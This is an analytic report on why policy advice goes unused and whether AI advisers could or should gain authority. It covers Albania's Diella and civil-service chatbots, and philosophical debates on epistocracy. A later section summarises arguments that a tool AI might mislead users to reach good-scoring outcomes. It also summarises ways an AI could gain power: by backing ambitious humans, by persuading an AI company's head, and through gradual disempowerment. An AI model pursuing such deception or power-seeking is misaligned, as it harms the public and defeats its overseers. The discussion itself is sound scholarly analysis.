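The researchers in both countries also worked on cheap letters that no party opposes. Congress had excellent access to the Treasury's forecast that the Reagan tax cuts would lose revenue, and passed them anyway. Neither study suggests that a better channel for advice would have stopped the cuts. Access and routine probably explain the most when the stakes are low and the sides have not formed. This describes much of what governments do, but few of the decisions that make the news.

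### When a window opens

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, gives the fullest account of timing. It draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the federal government in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see certain conditions as problems, perhaps after a crash or a bad set of figures. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes in the public mood and new people in office. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens and a proposal has a chance it did not have before. Somebody has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

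Policy entrepreneurs usually start with a solution and attach it to whatever problem is pressing. Advocates of public transport in American cities presented it first as an answer to congestion, then to pollution, and then to the energy shortage. Good advice that arrives after the policy window has closed may have no effect, like the reports that modellers in the 1970s delivered to policymakers who had forgotten commissioning them.

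Some opportunities to change policy come on a schedule, such as a budget or the renewal of an expiring law. An annual tax notice is a very small example, which may be why cities could improve one so easily. The Brazilian session was also well timed, weeks before the mayors took office. The same session might have had less effect in the third year of a term, though nobody has tested that.

AI should help an adviser who has to be ready at short notice. A draft proposal that once took a team several months can now be ready on the day a bridge collapses. But rivals can draft theirs just as quickly, and only a few proposals get through a policy window. Kingdon's account also explains past reforms much better than it predicts new ones, because the clearest sign that a window was open is that a proposal got through.

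### Seats in the cabinet and the boardroom

Several governments have tried to solve the problem of access by giving an AI system an official position. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, without a vote, from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025 and presented a system called SKAI as a voting member of its board. SKAI's role is therefore not purely advisory, but its one vote decides a matter only when the other members are almost evenly split.

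Both announcements described what the systems were going to do, so they cannot show that either has changed a decision. Cabinets and boards meet in private, and even an insider would find it hard to tell, because a minister who agrees with the system may already have held the same opinion. A board could find out by having its members write down their votes before and after seeing the system's advice, and publishing how often the votes differed.

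Albania's case is much better documented. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The Albanian Government's official list instead makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry called Diella.

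Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, arguing that the government had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in law. The Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the judges held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. They also found that the disputed provisions had no independent constitutional effect to review, and that the members lacked standing. When the full reasoning came out in November, Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarised it in a headline stating that no new ministry had been created. The president's decrees remain in force, but on the court's reasoning they gave Diella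 no public powers.

There is just as little evidence that Diella has had a real part in decisions. DW found none in October 2025, and an Albanian technology specialist called the system "just a chatbot". Ten months later Rama was still planning to give it a role in tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If the charges are true, these officials took part in the corruption that Diella was meant to stop.

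The post has succeeded as publicity. When parliament met to debate the new government's programme in September 2025, Rama showed a video of the avatar, in traditional dress, defending its own appointment. The session ended within minutes amid shouting and walkouts. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or its programme. A year later Rama was still presenting Diella, this time to the United Nations General Assembly, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. We can therefore learn little from Diella about whether a seat brings influence, because it never legally had one. The court did not need to settle the separate question of whether an AI system could rightfully hold such a post.

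### Chatbots on officials' desks

Britain has given its civil servants optional AI software, which has no official post or legal authority of its own. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, describes what happened to Redbox, the government's own summarising tool. In the summer of 2025 Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to have ChatGPT.

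British officials kept using AI after Redbox closed, much as the American cities kept sending their annual letters and changed only the wording. An official drafting a note for a minister has to read the background papers anyway, so a chatbot that summarises them becomes part of an existing job. In this respect the British tools have better access than Diella.

The effect of these tools is much harder to establish. Public registers list the tools that departments own but give limited information about how they affect decisions. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts to appear on and one about why small firms were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". None of this evidence identifies a decision that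 a chatbot changed, and heavy use of the tools does not show that there were any.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, asking it to organise his thoughts and add a few ideas. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts he had written as minister, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity. Both statements could be true if he regards the sessions as private thinking, but any influence they have on German policy leaves no official trace. Carol Weiss's difficulty of tracing influence arises here too, although in this case a written record of the conversation probably exists that outsiders cannot read.

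The most dramatic suspected case also involved no official post. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff rates. They found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch admits that the connection can't be proved. The formula is simple enough that an official could have thought of it unaided.

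Easy access may change the advice itself. In small tests, the group asked chatbots for an evidence-based view of a policy question and varied which politician the answer was for. In one example, switching from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the model's account of which position the evidence supported. This did not always happen. When it does, the minister gets prompt, well-presented advice that reflects the model's prediction of what a politician from that party would prefer, and better access only strengthens the influence of interests. Another problem is that some officials may trust such answers too readily.

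### What makes a channel work

The Congressional Budget Office has no cabinet seat and no vote in Congress, but its cost estimates are compulsory and arrive at a fixed point in a procedure that has to take place anyway. The successful letters in American cities had the same advantage on a much smaller scale. By this standard, the Emirati system's place in the cabinet could matter a good deal if ministers had to read its analysis before each decision, but very little if they may consult it when they like.

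Advice can fail even when it is a required step, if it answers the wrong question. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare staff an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Green (2025) explains in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* that caseworkers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the algorithm predicted the child's safety over two years, and that they often ignored it. The tool was part of the procedure and reached the right people on time, but its designers had not found out what those people were trying to decide.

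## The view that being right gives no right to rule

Some policy advice may rightly go unused, although so far in this report unused advice has looked like a failure of politics or of organisation. The Boston parents who forced the school district to drop its timetable may have been wrong about what was best for their children and still have been entitled to refuse it. If so, a system able to push the timetable through would have given teenagers more sleep by taking the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

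This view concerns normative legitimacy, the right to decide for others. Plato thought philosophers should rule because they knew best, and political theorists now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Most of the modern argument is about economists and educated voters, but it applies to software with few changes.

### The expert/boss fallacy

In a 2006 debate, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics and that countries should rely less on democracy. One alternative was to give more power to people who understand economics. The philosopher David Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that even if someone is right about what the law should be, it does not follow that they should make it.

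Estlund grants that some policies are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. But this knowledge justifies power only with a further principle, and the obvious candidate is that whoever really knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tests this principle on religion. If Catholicism were true, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else, and if they were powerful enough, they would only have to convince themselves that it was true. Few people would accept that, and the same reasoning applies to economists.

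He concludes that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, meaning acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. These points of view cover a wide range and include many mistaken ones. He does not require everybody's agreement, since some people are crazy or vicious.

Hardly any ranking of people by political wisdom could pass this test. Even a ranking by education, which looks like the best candidate, could fail because educated people may share some other trait that distorts their judgement. Caplan had allowed for race, class, gender and religion in his research. Estlund answered that people now know to check those factors, but there could be others that nobody has thought of. For his argument, it is enough that a reasonable citizen could believe this, whether or not Estlund did. Similarly, even if an AI advisory system does well in every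 test its developers have devised, a reasonable citizen could still suspect a bias that nobody has tested for.

Estlund admits in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, so he has to explain what entitles them to. His short answer, in *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), is that people who talk and think together can be expected to do better than chance, and that one can say so without ranking anyone above anyone else.

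Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, objects that Estlund's standard would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. A reasonable person can, for example, doubt that majorities do better than chance. The standard's effect also depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes that critics doubt whether anyone can draw that line in a principled way. Climate science cannot justify a law if people who reject it count as qualified, but excluding them requires someone to decide whose doubts count.

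*Estlund on Epistocracy*, another critique, offers a more modest reason not to hand power to experts, which is that the available options may depend on who chooses. Boston's parents might have lived with a somewhat worse timetable they had helped choose, but they refused the better one. This reason should satisfy even someone who cares only about results, but it doesn't apply where people would accept the experts' choice as readily as their own.

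### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authority is a service. According to *The Service Conception*, an article about his theory, the main condition is that people act better on the reasons they already have when they let the authority's commands guide them than they otherwise would.

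In Viehoff's example, someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board cannot carry out the treatment personally but can tell you what to do. You already had a duty to try to save the patient, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so you ought to follow them even though nobody elected the doctor. On this account, an AI system could have authority over people who never agreed to it, as long as its orders helped them do what they already ought to do.

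*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not correctly identify when a democratic government is legitimate. Norway's parliament, for instance, does not lose its authority to Danish officials just because they would run Norway slightly better than Norwegians do.

Viehoff accepts more of the service idea but thinks it gives experts little political power. Following an expert is supposed to make up for my own unreliability, and it can't do that if I am just as unreliable at picking the expert. A government also claims authority over nearly everyone in its territory, so most citizens would need good reason to obey the same expert. Voters can still prefer knowledgeable candidates, but the winner's authority then comes from the office, and expertise is only a reason for choosing who fills it.

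### An AI that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a minister gets 70% of yes-or-no policy decisions right and an AI system gets 95% right. If their mistakes are independent, 1,000 decisions would divide roughly like this.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister right | 665 | 35 |
| Minister wrong | 285 | 15 |

The AI seems to pass Raz's test easily. A minister who always followed the AI would make 950 good decisions instead of 700, and when the two disagreed, the AI would be right almost nine times in ten.

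But the minister has to know which system deserves this trust. Suppose several are available and the others are right only 40% of the time. If the minister picks the good one with probability *p*, following the chosen system gives a success rate of 0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.70 only if *p* is above about 0.55. For forecasts, the minister should be able to tell from past results which system does better.

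An adviser's judgement is harder to check on questions of value. A customer who cannot make shoes can still tell whether they fit. Viehoff points out that moral judgement allows no such independent check, because I have to assess an adviser's past moral judgements with the same faculty that the adviser was supposed to improve on. Whoever gave the AI its score of 95% must already have had the right answers. For a revenue forecast, the tax office supplies them a year later. But on whether more sleep for teenagers justifies a 7:15 start for small children, the score only measures agreement with whoever marked the test. Citizens with different values would mark it differently and trust different systems, so no single AI would have authority over them all.

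Citizens could instead obey an official AI simply because it was official, as young children obey their parents without being able to judge their wisdom. Everyone would then follow the same system. Viehoff thinks such policies are very unlikely to be worth adopting. With AI, an obvious danger is that people who obeyed without knowing why would not notice if an update had made the system worse.

He does allow a narrower kind of authority. If citizens have democratically imposed on themselves a duty to limit the spread of disease, a chief scientist may have authority over how they do it. The 95% system could qualify in the same way, as engineers do when legislatures leave a bridge's load calculations to them.

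Estlund's test is stricter. The AI's record gives it no authority unless that record could be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which is plausible for bridge loads but much less so for school timetables. However, he later took large differences in competence more seriously. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) compares rule by experts with interfering in people's lives to save them from mistakes. Adults have a right against such interference, but young children have much less of one. Rule by experts would also take something from voters, who in a democracy each have the same legal power over the others as the others have over them. Estlund asks whether their right to this equal power could also give way if citizens were incompetent enough and experts would do much better.

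He thinks it might, although being more competent is probably not enough. Being able to choose even better does not entitle anyone to take over a fairly sensible adult's choices. The person being overruled must also fall below some threshold of competence, which he does not specify. A minister who is right 70% of the time may well be above it, while one who is right 20% of the time probably is not.

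The comparison with private life weakens the minister's position in one respect, because bad laws harm other people. In the example above, a minister who ignored the AI would make 250 fewer good decisions in every thousand, and most of the people harmed would be members of the public. Estlund insists that defenders of democracy need an answer to this kind of argument, but does not try to give a general one there.

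### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

The American philosopher Jason Brennan thinks many voters are not competent. His paper *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that high-stakes decisions imposed by force must be made by competent and reasonable people, in a competent and reasonable way. He compares electorates with juries, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains. A defendant whose jury decided incompetently can fairly complain, even if 99% of juries do better. Elections also have serious consequences that governments enforce, so Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust. He thinks limiting the vote to competent people might also be unjust, but less so.

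This looks like the expert/boss fallacy, but Brennan has a reply, and *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the start of it. He agrees that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power over anyone. His principle justifies taking power from the incompetent but doesn't specify who should have it instead.

Excluding some voters, however, leaves the rest ruling over them, and that needs a separate justification. Estlund's doubt about educated people applies equally to people who pass a competence test, and a government could write the test to suit itself. A court can question twelve jurors fairly cheaply, but a government would spend a great deal testing millions of voters to remove votes that each had a tiny influence.

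Brennan's principle can still support a weaker claim, that a minister has a duty to consult the AI. A minister who refuses even to look at a highly reliable forecast before a serious decision is not deciding competently, and the people affected could fairly object. This duty would not give the AI any right to decide.

### Participation and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Elected parliaments depend heavily on input legitimacy, while an independent central bank depends mostly on keeping prices stable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Scharpf's view that the European Union relies almost entirely on its results, which leaves it exposed when people dispute them.

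Even if an AI were right 95% of the time, somebody would still have to judge its results. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see whether inflation met the target, question the governor and appoint someone else. Rost argues that this kind of oversight would fail with a system far more capable than its overseers. The system could influence the measures they used to assess it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people value. The argument is weaker where anyone can see the result, such as whether a bridge stays up.

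In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's objection to rule by experts to algorithms. He argued that if legitimate government requires procedures that people can take part in and understand, then algorithms that nobody can follow threaten it even when they decide well. Disclosure would help when algorithms are obscure only because their owners keep them secret. But some are too complex for people to follow even with full access, and Danaher doubted that keeping a human involved would fully solve that problem.

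In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when they sentence offenders, although its developer treated its workings as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

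Danaher's argument may count too many decisions as illegitimate. Few Americans could have followed the Treasury's tax model, and hardly any took part in building it. If a lack of understanding were enough to make a decision illegitimate, much of ordinary government would be illegitimate too.

### Explanations owed to the public

Existing governments have a better chance of meeting the standard that the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He asks what people use power for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results answer only the first of these questions. He argues that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and that people cannot properly authorise something, or withdraw their authorisation, if they have no way of finding out what it is.

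In his example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of its choices. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a real constable but has no authority over you, because he or she cannot show it.

Lazar concludes that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to the person affected. If an agency correctly refuses someone a benefit, that person may have little to complain about, but everyone else can still object if they never authorised the system that made the decision. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to tell whether the system as a whole works legitimately, but need not follow every calculation.

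According to a summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants the explanation to show that the training data were appropriate evidence, that the system is robust and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. It is likely to be hardest to show that the reasons are right, because a model can reach correct answers by relying on an accidental pattern in its data.

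Lazar goes further in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), where he calls it extremely unlikely that an AI system could ever itself be a justified authority, even if it reliably served human interests. His premises don't seem to require a claim this strong. If authorisation is what matters, a public that understood a system and could switch it off might authorise it for some tasks. He could reply that people would not understand a very powerful system or be able to switch it off.

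Legislatures gave government agencies broad powers because agency staff had expertise and could respond flexibly to new conditions. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued that agencies give up both advantages, and the case for their powers, when they hand their work to software. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises the procedural damage they describe: agencies refuse benefits without being able to explain why, change their rules by updating a model instead of consulting the public, and leave courts little or no record to review.

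An agency could answer that a system with 95% accuracy gives it better expertise than it ever had. But the legislature could run the software itself, and might wonder why it needs the agency. The agency would have a better defence if it kept staff who could tell when the system was wrong. Those staff would need to keep making some of the judgements themselves to stay in practice.

### What people accept

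Good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy either. Abiri's example is social media, which let far more people speak and organise, yet many people still objected to a handful of companies setting the rules.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020) in which 572 participants considered decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. They thought politicians acting alone left citizens the most room to take part. They rated politicians working with AI about the same as politicians without it on the quality of the process and its results, and they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so people who now use AI every day might answer differently. The participants also judged descriptions of decisions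 and did not have to live with the results.

AI can also make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display then shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using the display increased their trust, their understanding of other people's views and how legitimate they found the decisions.

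That would help a government carry out a sound policy, but it could equally help with a bad one, since the decisions stayed the same. The display also strengthened the right to decide only if hearing people out is part of what makes a decision legitimate. Lazar would still ask who had authorised it.

A few voters have had the chance to choose AI directly. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo. He promised to let AI determine policies from city data, and presented this as a response to the city's ageing population (SoraNews24, *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI to manage politics*, 2018). He lost, but *Robot's mayoral race*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, records that he won thousands of votes.

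A vote for Matsuda could express trust in AI, distrust of politicians or a liking for novelty, so his total is a poor measure of how many residents would accept being governed by AI. But the election gave them a choice. If he had won, residents would have authorised Tama's AI policies by ordinary democratic means and could have voted them out at the next election.

Public acceptance does not guarantee that an institution can do its job. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, Ray (2026) simulates an agency whose grant decisions have come to look political. Scientists can refuse to review proposals, flood the agency with new ones, or both. The agency turns to AI reviewers, which the public can accept, reject or challenge in court. It can also offer human reviewers extra emergency pay, but the public may see this as a bribe.

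In the standard version of the model, every simulated agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and chance affected only whether public trust recovered. In a coarser version, roughly half the agencies appeared to recover fully, and about one in six became what Ray calls a "zombie" institution, which kept processing grants after trust in it had collapsed.

None of these figures comes from a real agency, and the two main American science funders currently prohibit AI in peer review. Ray also left trust out of the equation for how much AI reviewing the agency needs, which partly explains why trust and capacity can change independently. The two versions differ so much that the percentages are not useful as forecasts.

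### Advice that the public can contest

This view allows AI a large advisory role. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a public may use AI to find out what its members think, but would lose control of its own affairs if it had to accept the answer. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey would go a little further and let expert institutions issue directives, as long as these gave citizens several workable options.

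The power to refuse matters even when the adviser means well. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher whose work Rost draws on, argues that people are unfree if somebody could interfere in their lives unchecked, even if nobody ever does. A perfectly benevolent AI that nobody could overrule would still leave people unfree in this sense.

Boston's district could have used its model in a way that fits this view by publishing four timetables, each with its savings and earliest start, and showing them to parents before the vote. Parents would have needed the underlying data and enough time to ask for a fifth. The committee might still have chosen a worse timetable than the one the model ranked highest. On this view that would be acceptable, but it depends on the subject. Some teenagers lose sleep if the public rejects good advice about school hours, but people die if it rejects good advice about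 vaccines. In the vaccine case, it is much harder to put aside Estlund's question of how large a gap in competence would justify overruling the public.

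## The view that enough intelligence turns into power

The question of whether anyone may overrule the public matters in practice only if someone is able to. An advisory AI cannot do so today, but on the fourth view of the gap, this is only a limit of present systems. On this view, a system much better than people at solving problems should find ways around obstacles such as stubborn ministers, missing votes and forgotten mailings.

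The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to a system that far exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly every field. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman discuss the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought such a system might develop. His list includes hacking and technology research, as well as social manipulation and strategizing, which means planning how to reach distant goals. Bostrom sees charm and political cunning as cognitive skills, though many people think of them as separate from intelligence. Knowing what will move a hesitant senator, or when to wait, depends on predicting what people will do. On this view, a language model that does not know which officials really make a decision merely lacks some information, which a good strategist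 would try to get.

Intelligence might also break a deadlock without persuading anybody. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, and expect it to enormously increase what an economy can produce. The extra wealth might pay for a bargain that even the parents' council in the made-up school district would accept. It would help less where the parties disagree about values or status.

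### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom distinguished three kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad, long-range aims. Boston could have asked an oracle which school start times would save the most money. A genie told to introduce those times would have written to the parents, rebooked the buses and stopped. A sovereign in charge of the city's education would have decided for itself whether the start times needed to change.

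Advisory AI is an oracle in this scheme. Bostrom pointed out that an oracle could give immense power to whoever asked it questions. He also thought that a genie good enough at working out what its owner really wanted would behave much like a sovereign.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting a safer design that he called a tool. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores many possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person to consider, while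 the agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool's summary to deceive anyone, since the tool isn't instructed to maximise anything through it. He thought it was a mistake even to describe such a program as wanting something. He expected that very capable AI could run this way, since almost all existing software could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that both steps are harder than they sound. A planner cannot check every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a solution, researchers took about 30 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and then to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. A system that beat people at planning in general would have to do this kind of original research itself, so it would be far more than a larger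 Google Maps.

Summarizing a program's reasoning is also difficult. If somebody asks a chess program why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The user can take the move on faith, or the designers can require explanations that people understand. To produce such explanations, the program needs a model of the user and has to search for words that will have the right effect on the user's beliefs. It is then choosing actions by their effects on a person, although it only displays text.

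The failure depends on how the designers score those effects. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program accurately reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. If the designers score only how good the outcome is, a false statement that leads the user to a good outcome may score higher than the truth.

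Policy advice could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company trains its system using records of which recommendations officials later adopted. Even though nobody told the system to seek influence, training will favour whatever wording gets plans adopted, even if it misleads. Karnofsky could reply that the company should not train it like that, and should keep the calculation separate from the display. Separating them is easy in Google Maps but much harder in a language model, where the same network works out the answer and words it.

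Yudkowsky showed that a tool can be dangerous, but not that every useful tool must be. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) likewise questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea borrowed from models of human decision-makers. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both partly right about what people would choose to build. Chatbots mostly display answers, as Karnofsky expected. But Yudkowsky noted that most software acts without human approval, because getting approval is usually not worth the effort. A car, for example, changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. By 2026, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), many people were letting AI answer their emails and text messages unsupervised.

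### Power through persuasion

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could gain power with much less persuasive ability than the system some people fear, which could talk anyone into anything. The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who believed that power works something like an efficient market, in which people notice any new way of gaining influence and push back. It argues that several people have gained power despite such resistance. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states with human abilities, and Stalin had enough control of his to get an atomic bomb built. An AI could choose an ambitious person and help them do the same.

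Perhaps these men were lucky in their times. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. The essay argues that an AI could also wait, and could back many people at once and drop those who got nowhere. If 100 candidates each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time, but if each had one chance in 100,000, that would fall to 0.1%. History is a poor guide to each candidate's real chance, because the historical record mostly covers those who succeeded. Nor would the chances be independent, since police who uncovered one plot would look for others.

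The historical cases also involved much more than persuasion. Bonaparte was a victorious general before he ruled France, and Lenin had a disciplined party with armed supporters. By the essay's own account, religions have grown mainly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption, because adults are hard to convert. The essay's more worrying suggestion is that an AI might need to persuade only the head of an AI company, who already expects good things from the technology and whose models write code that runs almost everywhere.

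Experiments described in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans, so AI may already have a slight advantage in text. If the essay is right, to turn that advantage into power a system would also have to seek power and be able to pursue it for years. If every politician had an equally persuasive assistant, much of the advantage should cancel out, as it did when both sides in Congress had models. It would not cancel out if one company kept the best system for itself.

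### Power through trust

An AI adviser can also gain power by being right so often that people stop checking its advice, even if it isn't especially eloquent and doesn't want anything. Chess players have already reached this point. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a program could beat a program alone, but according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person had become useless by about 2013.

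Trust in an AI adviser builds faster when the results of its advice come in sooner. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row, compared with 60% for one that is right 95% of the time, so ten results can help a minister distinguish between them. Ten results take less than two weeks for a daily forecast of hospital admissions. They would take 20 years for prison reforms judged by reoffending figures that take two years to arrive, if the ministry tried one reform at a time. Trust will therefore probably develop first in routine administration. Ministers might then make the easy mistake of extending it to larger questions on which the system has no record.

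In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that plays down the danger of AI taking control, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They mean this as a safeguard, and it would stop an unreliable system. It also fairly describes how a reliable system would gain real authority over those decisions.

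### Power through dependence

People could also lose the ability to refuse AI because their institutions no longer work without it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that these systems need people. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and wages have made up about 60% of the country's national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator has to keep the police loyal.

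If AI does most of this work, the need disappears. Companies and states that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't, so even leaders who dislike the change feel pressure to go along with it. Taxes come increasingly from AI profits. Automated security forces cannot refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the state can predict protests and prevent them. The law may become so complicated that citizens need AI to understand it. All of this could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its operators ask.

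Kulveit and colleagues use oil-rich states as a precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway fits this argument poorly, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions can evidently survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its courts and police, and a heavily automated state might not need its citizens for this work.

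The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the state instead protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more control over what they read and hear. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

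Their milder scenario is the most relevant to advisory AI. Elections continue, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Oversight boards survive, but they need more AI to review the first systems' work. In the harsher scenario, people may struggle to afford food and energy in an economy that appears to be booming, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

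*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers, the state would still need people, and they would keep much of their leverage.

### Intelligence without power

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that greater intelligence would bring power by itself. They use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). After developers improve a model, somebody has to build a useful product from it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Different things slow each step, and many of them lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example,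 American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

Better wording would not have helped the American cities' new letters, for example, because nobody had the job of sending them. Doing well on a test also does not guarantee being useful at work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

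Access to AI also spreads faster than its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since both figures were collected.

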